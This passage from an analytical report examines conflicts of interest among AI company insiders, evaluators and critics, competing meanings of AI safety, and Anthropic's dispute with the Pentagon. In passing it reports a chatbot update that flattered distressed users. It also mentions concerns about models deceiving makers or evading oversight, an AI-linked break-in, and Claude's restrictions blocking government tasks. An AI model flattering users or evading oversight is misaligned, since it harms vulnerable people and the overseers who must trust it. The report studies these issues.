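A better solution would be to pay cash instead of shares, at the same total value, to the people whose judgments help decide whether a model is released. They could sell their existing shares on a fixed schedule. They would still depend on the company for a salary, but a bad test result would no longer threaten most of their savings. This would cost Anthropic little, because only a few dozen people would need these terms.

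An employee's warning can be more believable if they own shares in the company. Courts sometimes admit a second-hand statement that damaged the speaker's own interests, on the theory that people rarely say such things unless they believe them. An employee who argues for a delay can tell colleagues that it will lower the value of everyone's shares, including their own. This argument is less convincing outside the company, because many people believe that warnings of extinction help to sell AI.

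Asking people with no financial interest in AI companies can help test whether money explains the fear of an AI catastrophe. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10 per cent or higher. Company leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is strong evidence that money did not create the fear. It doesn't show whether money makes insiders too confident that their own employer is part of the solution, which is the belief that outside critics dispute.

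Anthropic has tried to give people with no financial stake in the company some control over it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of "financially disinterested trustees" who can elect a majority of the board. But the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that they can overrule the trust if employees join them. The founders might need that power if the trustees proved incompetent. It also lets the people with the most money at stake override trustees who were chosen for their financial independence.

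### Evaluators who depend on the companies

Third-party evaluators have a different conflict, because they cannot do their work unless the companies give them access. METR has gone further than most to limit its financial ties. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has written that it had taken no payment from frontier AI companies for running evaluations. It relies on donations and cannot accept any made by, or at the direction of, those companies' employees. However, the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR tries to reduce its conflicts and promises to disclose in its reports any that remain.

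Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, revealed only in December 2024 that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. Epoch's *Our funding* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access much like an employee's, which goes beyond the usual pre-release testing. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

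Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR had too few staff, some of them would fail the independence rules for accountants, and Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority whenever it liked. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

The objection about social ties is hard to satisfy fully because the few people qualified for this work have mostly studied, worked or lived near one another. METR could still keep anyone with a partner, close friend or recent job at a company off that company's assessment. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. An evaluator who expects to need the company's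 permission next year has a reason to soften this year's report, even if no one asks them to.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard, but it depends on Anthropic operationally because its team needs the company's offices, computers and permission. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, a commercial partner that planned to train about 30,000 of its own staff to use Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a business reason to keep the relationship friendly.

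Evaluators also have an interest in arguing for more evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) contends that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking a role as an embedded evaluator at the time. But readers can check the argument, and it is sound, because the model behind most of the attack was for research only and a test before public release would never have covered it.

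### The audits promised to the White House

According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI counts its November agreements with four outside groups towards this pledge. Mowshowitz considered the four groups credible, but if OpenAI's interpretation is right, a company can keep the pledge by using evaluators it chose itself.

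The history of accounting gives a reason to care who hires outside critics. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors.

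Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they describe choosing some factories at random for a new system. A central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned each one to a factory, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

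Repeat checks would work less well for AI, because a second engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its makers. Assigning evaluators and paying them centrally could work just as well if the companies paid into a common fund and a public body chose the evaluator. Amodei now favours something close to this. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. Licensing would make it harder for a company to reject an evaluator only if the company could not choose among the licence holders.

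### The interests of the critics

A large group of scientists, campaigners and technology founders published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) the day before Anthropic's listing. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Some of the group have businesses that could benefit if investors or customers agreed. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a direct competitor, and now runs River AI. Guillaume Verdon and George Hotz run companies that develop AI hardware. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on the open models that compete with Anthropic's closed ones. Hugging Face was also in early talks to become one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. If those talks succeed, Wolf should have no part in the evaluation, because he has already publicly judged the company.

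The statement's website lists these people's jobs at companies, so readers can take them into account. Most of the roughly 90 people it displays are academics, writers and campaigners with no obvious business interest, including Christopher Kutz, a philosopher who writes about complicity.

The disclosure is weaker for the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center organised the statement. The contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the Center. However, the Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the Center as having "joined" a coalition, which makes it sound like one signatory among many.

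Hendrycks is listed there only as the Center's executive director. He has also advised xAI and the AI data company Scale AI, each for a symbolic salary of one dollar, and the website doesn't indicate whether he still does. The salary is too small to be a motive, but an advisory role at xAI is still a relationship with a competitor of Anthropic. In 2025 he defended xAI's testing of Grok 4. He could reply that the statement attacks Anthropic for using safety as a brand, which xAI has hardly done. Even so, signatories and readers should have been told about the role, or that it had ended.

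Hendrycks handled an earlier conflict better. In 2024 the Center's political arm sponsored California's SB 1047 while he owned part of Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and might have gained customers from the law. After critics pointed this out, he gave up his stake.

Campaign groups also have to raise money. A group whose donors fear extinction would probably lose them if it concluded that the danger was small. Refusing company money doesn't remove this pressure. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's present effects on society, has taken no corporate donations since mid-2022, according to Longterm Wiki, but it still needs foundations that share its concerns. The Future of Life Institute has a further conflict, because its chair and its president both signed the statement while the institute was grading Anthropic against its rivals. Its panel of outside experts provides some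 separation, and the institute could add more by keeping people who campaign against a company from choosing the experts and questions.

### Whether safety groups keep quiet

Hendrycks has claimed that AI safety groups stayed silent about Anthropic because they feared losing funding or relationships. The claim is plausible, because a small nonprofit can see the risk of offending donors with ties to Anthropic even if nobody threatens it. Much of the field's money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave Epoch $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main funders, was an early investor in Anthropic, although he has reportedly moved much of that stake into a nonprofit. Anthropic's employees are also becoming some of the richest potential donors in the field, and the company matches part of what they give. Mowshowitz notes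 that Anthropic has contributed 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

The signatures fit the claim. The displayed signatories include leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, which oppose the race to build superintelligence and don't need access to a company's models. None of the displayed signatories lists METR, Apollo, Redwood Research or Epoch as an affiliation.

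But the same pattern would appear if nobody were afraid. METR's staff had a good professional reason not to sign, since an evaluator that had signed could hardly claim to assess Anthropic impartially. Others may have thought the statement unfair, or not wanted to sign alongside people who want AI built as fast as possible. Anthropic has also received plenty of criticism. Amodei told one critic that something would be wrong if a company of its size were not "harshly criticized basically every day". A chief executive is right to tell that to people who worry about speaking up, though living with such criticism is harder than writing about it.

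An anonymous survey could distinguish between these explanations. If most staff at the silent groups agreed with the statement and said they hadn't signed because of funding, Hendrycks would be right. If most disagreed with it, that would be enough to explain their silence. Until someone asks them, the claim is a reason for caution about treating silence as approval, but it doesn't show that any particular group was afraid.

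### OpenAI's subpoenas

Critics can also face pressure from a company's lawyers. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its plans to become a more conventional business, and OpenAI later countersued. In 2025 OpenAI used that case to send subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised those plans, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute.

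One evening in August, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Calvin made it public in October. OpenAI asked about any links between Encode and Elon Musk, and also demanded Encode's private communications about SB 53, the California safety bill Encode was supporting at the time. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

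Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the lawsuit, and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding it. He had a point, since the public would want to know if a competitor were secretly paying for a campaign against OpenAI. But OpenAI needed only a list of donors to answer that question, and messages about a state safety bill would not have helped. Former employees might stop talking to a watchdog if they thought the company could obtain their names. The justification was also weaker for the Midas Project, which had taken no part in Musk's case.

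Encode refused to hand over the documents, and Calvin said OpenAI did not pursue the matter. SB 53 became law that September. Both groups have continued to criticise AI companies despite the subpoenas. But Johnston said that insurers afterwards refused to cover the Midas Project, which could matter more to a tiny organisation than the subpoena itself. Any group considering criticising OpenAI could now expect the same.

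Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly on the day Calvin described the subpoena. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great", that he was possibly risking his career, and that OpenAI must not become a frightening power. He was criticising his own employer's treatment of its opponents and had nothing obvious to gain. OpenAI disbanded his team in February 2026 but kept him on as chief futurist. His case suggests that a senior employee can criticise the company's conduct and keep a job there, though the dispute was about legal tactics rather than whether to release a model.

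## Disagreement over which harms safety work should address

Safety staff and critics often mean different things by "safety", so they can misunderstand each other even when neither has anything to gain from a dispute. A team that has spent a year testing whether models could help someone make a biological weapon believes it has been doing safety work, but a critic worried about what chatbots tell suicidal teenagers may think the same team has neglected safety.

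### The AI Now Institute's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in comments republished by the institute that Anthropic has, since its first safety policy, focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on harm from current models, including ordinary chatbot errors. People have already used Claude to commit fraud, to try to write malware, and to steal Mexican government data. When Anthropic weakened its policy in February 2026, Khlaaf said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was open for business. That motive is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's refusal the same month to give the Pentagon the contract terms it wanted.

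*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) criticizes AI companies' methods, starting from the engineering definition of safety as freedom from intolerable risk. Under that definition, somebody has to decide which risks are tolerable before anyone can test whether a system is safe. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, thought that in a democracy technologists should estimate the risks and leave that decision to society. For nuclear power, he proposed a maximum annual risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 per person, the same limit that British regulators later adopted for the public. AI companies choose their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

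Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how companies use the term "safety case". An engineer writes one to show that a system meets a target already set, but Google DeepMind's framework described using a safety case to set the target. The targets are often vague. Engineers grade a protective system by how often it fails when needed, and a claim that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" can't be graded that way. The lowest of the four grades allows up to one failure in ten, and the highest allows no more than one in 10,000, so a filter that missed 5 per cent of requests for help with a weapon would earn the lowest grade.

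They also argue that nobody can certify a system as safe in general. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type, and would not accept a high score on a test for all kinds of vehicles. By the same reasoning, a hospital or an army can learn very little from a general-purpose model's system card about whether the model is safe for its purposes.

This is a good argument about evidence, but it doesn't establish that present harms should come first, because an engineer's definition of safety covers any intolerable risk, including extinction. Khlaaf and Myers West call existential risks speculative, and in April 2025 they could fairly say that much of the evidence came from hypothetical scenarios. The break-in at Hugging Face the following year was a real incident, though far less serious than extinction.

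### Gebru, Bender and the dispute with AI ethics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, object to the priorities of AI safety more than to its methods. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed none of the harm already occurring. They listed exploited workers, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" made these harms worse by exaggerating what the systems could do and drawing attention away from the companies that built them. They wanted people such as gig workers, artists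 and migrants subject to automated border controls to have a say in how companies use AI.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later argued that engineers can't properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety, according to an abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. They also trace the ambition to build AGI to the eugenics movement and accuse AGI's supporters of using the language of safety to "evade accountability", according to DAIR's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asks whether "TESCREAL", their label for this group of beliefs, is informative. Even if the history is right, an idea's origins don't show that it is false. The argument about testing is better because it doesn't depend on anyone's ideology.

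People often describe the dispute as a schism between "AI safety" and "AI ethics". Bender rejected that description as ahistorical, in remarks reproduced by OODA Loop. The names are also unhelpful, because discrimination can endanger the people it affects and preventing extinction is an ethical aim.

### Severity and irreversibility

Safety teams usually defend their priorities by arguing that the possible harm is very large and could not be undone. A company can withdraw a model that discriminates against job applicants, and a court can order it to compensate them. Neither remedy exists after a catastrophe that kills most people. Regulators, courts and journalists are also already working on discrimination and fraud, while few people outside the companies can test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities.

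This is a good reason to give catastrophe a large share of a safety team's time, but a team could use the same reasoning to dismiss any harm it can measure in favour of one it can't. Suppose one project would prevent 100 deaths a year, and another would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. In a population of 8.2 billion, the second project saves 820 expected lives, so it appears far better. But no researcher could tell such a small reduction from none at all.

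Present harms are also less reversible than some people suppose. A wrongly arrested person may never get their job back, and a suicide is as irreversible for the person who dies as any catastrophe. A single researcher has to choose between problems, but a company with thousands of employees can pay for work on both present harms and catastrophic risks. It would have a poor excuse for assigning nobody to a known, measurable harm.

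### How far the two agendas overlap

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh think this dispute hides a lot of common ground. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), their review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, an ordinary reliability problem, and that only a few addressed existential risk directly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider existential risk important, but worry that treating it as the whole field would drive away researchers who doubt it. The review largely left out online forums and unpublished papers, where much of the work on catastrophe appears, so it probably makes the field look more conventional than it is.

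*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a later and broader study by the same researchers, compared 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Both sets covered how to explain a model's decisions, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one set: management by algorithm and ways to challenge automated decisions in the ethics papers, and recursive self-improvement and collusion between AI agents in the safety papers.

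The two literatures have also grown more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may have contributed by making all papers sound similar. They read only titles and abstracts, and one person sorted the papers into categories. The study is good evidence that the two groups could share research, but weaker evidence that they would agree on whether to release a product, because people can study the same problem and still disagree about whether it is bad enough to stop a release.

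### A chatbot that flatters distressed users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, praising bad ideas and endorsing people's doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing the update within days. The update had done well in automated tests, and a trial suggested that users liked it, although some expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. Earlier that month, OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the list of catastrophic risks it tracked.

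The table shows what safety engineers might do with a similar update under three definitions of their job.

| Meaning of safety | What to measure | What to block |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe | Whether the flattery is part of a wider habit of deceiving people or gaming training | The release, if the habit appears in tests of sabotage or evading oversight |
| Keeping risk tolerable in a specified use | How often the chatbot endorses self-harm or stopping medication when a distressed person suggests it | The release, if the failure rate exceeds a limit that someone outside the product team set in advance |
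| Protecting people from present harm | Whether users become isolated or dependent over several months, and which groups fare worst | Training that rewards time spent with the chatbot, and access for groups who are badly affected |

The definition of safety matters because chatbots have so many users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. If the chatbot encouraged just one in a thousand of them towards suicide, that would be 1,200 people a week. An engineer who tests only for catastrophic risks could approve the model without measuring this harm.

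Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, as a safety problem and emotional over-reliance as an ethics problem. In this case the flattery causes the over-reliance, so the two groups would do better to test them together. Researchers who fear catastrophe also have reason to care about flattery, because a model that learns to please its raters has learned to pursue their approval instead of their real interests. The safety engineer's rule seems best for deciding whether to release the update, because it requires someone to set an acceptable failure rate beforehand. But the engineer would need ethics researchers to point out harms that build up slowly, since a test of single conversations would miss them.

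### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Military customers make safety harder to define, because some of them want to harm people and can do so lawfully. Several AI companies once avoided military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI also prohibited "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI dropped its ban in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025. By July 2025, the Pentagon had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies usually justify this work by arguing that democracies need the best AI to defend themselves against authoritarian states.

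Anthropic loosened its rules for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, demanded on 24 February 2026 that it accept "all lawful uses" within three days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that the law gave poor protection against surveillance, because agencies can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI could combine these into a profile of almost anyone.

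The two prohibitions concerned weapons and surveillance, not AI taking over the world. A safety engineer would recognise the argument about unreliable weapons, and critics of present harms have warned about surveillance for years. In this dispute, Anthropic took a serious commercial risk over the kinds of harm that critics accuse it of neglecting.

The government retaliated on 27 February, when President Trump announced that it would cancel Anthropic's contract and Hegseth said he would label the company a "supply chain risk". Hegseth also announced that businesses working with the military could not deal with Anthropic at all, which the Center for AI Safety thought exceeded his department's authority. In March the Pentagon formally excluded Claude from its systems and from defence contracts, and ordered staff to remove it within 180 days. OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon hours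 after the February announcements. It later amended the agreement to prohibit domestic surveillance, though sceptics thought the wording was vague enough to allow some.

### What the courts decided

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, and two courts have reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and had no real basis for believing that it would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

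On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that a company can pose a supply chain risk without any bad motive, because the law defines the risk by the company's actions. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't keep using old versions. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supports regulating AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that, according to the court, Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks.

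Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate subversion, such as sabotage, not for a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In late November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

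The Pentagon has a safety argument, because an engineer would consider software hazardous if it might refuse an order during a battle. Starr's view that technologists shouldn't decide how much risk society accepts also seems to favour the government, and the appeals court held that the President and the Secretary must balance the competing risks. But Anthropic's refusal didn't decide the matter for the country, because the Pentagon could buy from a competitor and did. The government's authority to choose its weapons doesn't give it a right to a particular company's help, so cancelling the contract is much easier to defend than trying to cut Anthropic off from other customers.

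### How staff responded

Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse the demands that Anthropic had refused. In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over its Pentagon deal. She thought surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they got.

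These employees were helping a competitor, so they probably did not act for commercial reasons. They did not stop OpenAI's deal, although the company amended it under public criticism. Google's staff achieved more in 2018, when the industry was less committed to military work and Google could easily give up one small contract.

### Claude and the war in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, a day after Trump announced the end of Anthropic's contract. Palantir now supplies Maven, the system that began as the project Google's staff opposed. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too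 much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Nobody outside the government has established whether Claude processed information about the school, what it produced if it did, or whether anyone checked the result. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. It would therefore be wrong to say that Claude chose the target or to rule out that it played a part.

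The reported use seems to fall outside both of Anthropic's prohibitions, because people still approved the strikes. But human approval may not mean much at a rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Twenty officers working in parallel without a break would have less than half an hour per target, including the time needed to notice that a building had become a school. A rule against autonomous weapons does little to prevent mistakes that rushed reviewers miss, and a safety engineer would also want to know how often tired people catch the model's mistakes.

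### Duties outside the assigned remit

Suppose a researcher on Anthropic's safety team is studying whether models deceive their users and finds that Claude often repeats outdated facts from old documents with complete confidence. The researcher then learns that military analysts use Claude to summarise files on possible targets, but another team is responsible for military use.

There are good reasons to respect that division of work. The researcher may know nothing about the laws of war or how analysts check a summary, and a safety team that tried to judge every use of a model would do its own job badly. Being an expert on deception also does not give anyone special authority to decide whether a war is just.

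However, the paramount clause covers any danger to the public that an engineer knows about, whichever department is responsible. In Case 89-7, NSPE's board considered an engineer who was hired to inspect the structure of an occupied apartment building and learned from the owner that its electrical and mechanical systems broke safety codes. The engineer was no expert in those systems and had agreed to keep the report confidential, but the board still held that the engineer should have told the public authorities. The case shows that a danger falling outside an engineer's assignment is a weak reason for keeping quiet about it, though the comparison isn't exact, because the building broke a written code and no equivalent standard exists for summarising target files.

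The researcher should therefore tell whoever is responsible for government customers about the fault, and make sure the warning reaches the people using the model. If nobody is responsible, the researcher should press senior managers to appoint someone. They don't have to investigate every military use themselves, and a manager's slow reply doesn't entitle them to reveal classified information to the press. If they object to the war itself, they can ask for other work or resign, but that is a decision of conscience that any employee could make.

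The duty is stronger when other people rely on the researcher's own results. If a sales team cites a safety evaluation to reassure the Pentagon, the researchers who wrote it should point out that they never tested the model for use in choosing targets. They could prevent much of this confusion by listing in every system card the important uses their tests did not cover.

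## Why insiders and critics judge the same company differently

Some disputes arise because people define safety differently, but people who share a definition and fear the same catastrophe still reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Anthropic provokes more of these arguments than its rivals because many of its staff and fiercest critics agree that AI could kill everyone.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

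On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, its critics published a three-sentence attack on the company, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about the dangers of AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first". They accused it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, although it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They concluded that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and called on people to oppose its "reckless attempt to amass power", supposedly for everyone's good.

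The Center for AI Safety organised the statement. In *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, and several novelists. Many of them want incompatible things. Nate Soares wants to halt the development of superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Émile Torres, who regards the pursuit of AGI as an heir to eugenics, signed alongside Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. Constantin quotes Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, saying that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company persuading itself that its dominance serves everyone.

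A single ideology probably doesn't explain agreement among people this different, but they may have signed for different reasons. "Self-serving regulation" could mean rules too weak to stop a dangerous model, or rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. The signatories proposed no remedy, and it is hard to think of one that Soares and Verdon would both accept.

The Center made three more specific charges when it announced the statement. One was that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic could sincerely believe that the technology is both dangerous and profitable, so this charge is really about whether the company should go ahead with it.

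The Center also said that Anthropic had "quietly" dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic did drop them, but "quietly" is an unfair description of the February 2026 rewrite, which Anthropic published and its chief science officer explained to *Time*. The Center's last charge was that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety bills. Anthropic did get a proposed oversight body removed from California's SB 1047, but it later supported SB 53.

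The signatories singled out Anthropic because they think that it, unlike its rivals, uses a reputation for safety to its advantage. This is a good reason to hold the company to its own words, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than a competitor that makes no safety promises.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei had answered similar charges a month earlier, after Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The journalist Shakeel Hashim thought the draft read as if business interests had won out over safety (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, now chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode, replied on 19 October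 that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue.

Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year and asked what kind of company it was. Amodei posted a long answer two days later. He thanked Calvin, agreed that some of the nine were mistakes, and rejected the overall verdict. The table combines Calvin's list with Mowshowitz's summary of Amodei's answers, and notes what each disagreement seems to be mainly about.

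| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A team to design Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business | Effect on the race |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Ordinary business | Effect on the race |
| Claude "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks | Ordinary business | Facts only insiders know |
| Heavy use of computing to speed up AI research | Ordinary business | Effect on the race |
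| A scaling policy without the unilateral pledge to pause | Needed for flexibility | Trust in future conduct |
| A separate, weaker compliance framework | Needed for flexibility | Trust in future conduct |
| The letter to Congress about Claude's hacking | Could have been handled better | Facts only insiders know |
| The remark "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better | Whether racing is wrong whatever its effects |
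| The draft federal bill | Could have been handled better | Better than the alternatives, or good enough |

"Ordinary business" is a weak answer to Calvin because Calvin's objection was to the business itself. Amodei also pointed out that the first four items came before his September call for the industry to slow down. That defends him against a charge of hypocrisy only if Anthropic changed course afterwards, and the evidence on this is mixed. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, but at the end of the month Amodei announced the six-week training delay.

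Amodei also listed nine acts by Anthropic that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. The company had supported SB 53, filtered biological questions strictly, held back Mythos, called for regulation, refused the Pentagon's terms, backed export controls, turned away Chinese-controlled companies, published long risk reports, and planned to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. He thought these acts "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

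Some of these acts were plainly expensive. Five per cent of Anthropic would be worth $75 billion at its listing valuation of $1.5 trillion. Amodei wrote that by keeping Mythos from general release between February and June, the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), noted that he gave no figures for the revenue lost or the risk avoided. Mowshowitz accepted that the losses were substantial, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

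Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety, and Calvin's is good evidence that it is trying hard to stay ahead. Amodei's own strategy requires both, but one list doesn't offset the other. Refusing the Pentagon's terms, for example, doesn't make the letter to Congress any more accurate.

### Facts that only insiders know

Outsiders can't tell from Calvin's third item how worried they should be. Claude might "lead" a task by drafting a plan that an engineer then checks, or by working unsupervised for days. Anthropic's engineers know which is more common. The METR team working in Anthropic's offices could settle much of this by publishing a definition of "lead", the share of Claude's work that people review, and how often reviewers find a serious fault.

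The dispute over the letter to Congress shows that evidence can end this kind of disagreement. Anthropic withdrew its explanation after further experiments, and Calvin and Amodei then agreed that the letter had been a mistake.

Even when insiders and critics agree on what a company did, they may disagree about why. People inside the company see how rushed a decision was and who argued against it, so they tend to regard a bad outcome as a mistake. Outsiders see only the outcome and may infer that the company intended it. Early drafts and internal comments would often show which explanation is right, but companies rarely publish them.

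Insiders also know less than outsiders sometimes assume. A researcher who studies deception in models may never have met the company's lobbyists. Anyone who had read the leaked bill could judge it as well as most of Anthropic's staff could.

### Better than its rivals, or safe enough

If an insider compares Anthropic with OpenAI and a critic compares Anthropic with a safe company, they can agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts. Mowshowitz writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

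The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index illustrates the problem. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of them answered, then sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company in each area against absolute standards, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

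| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
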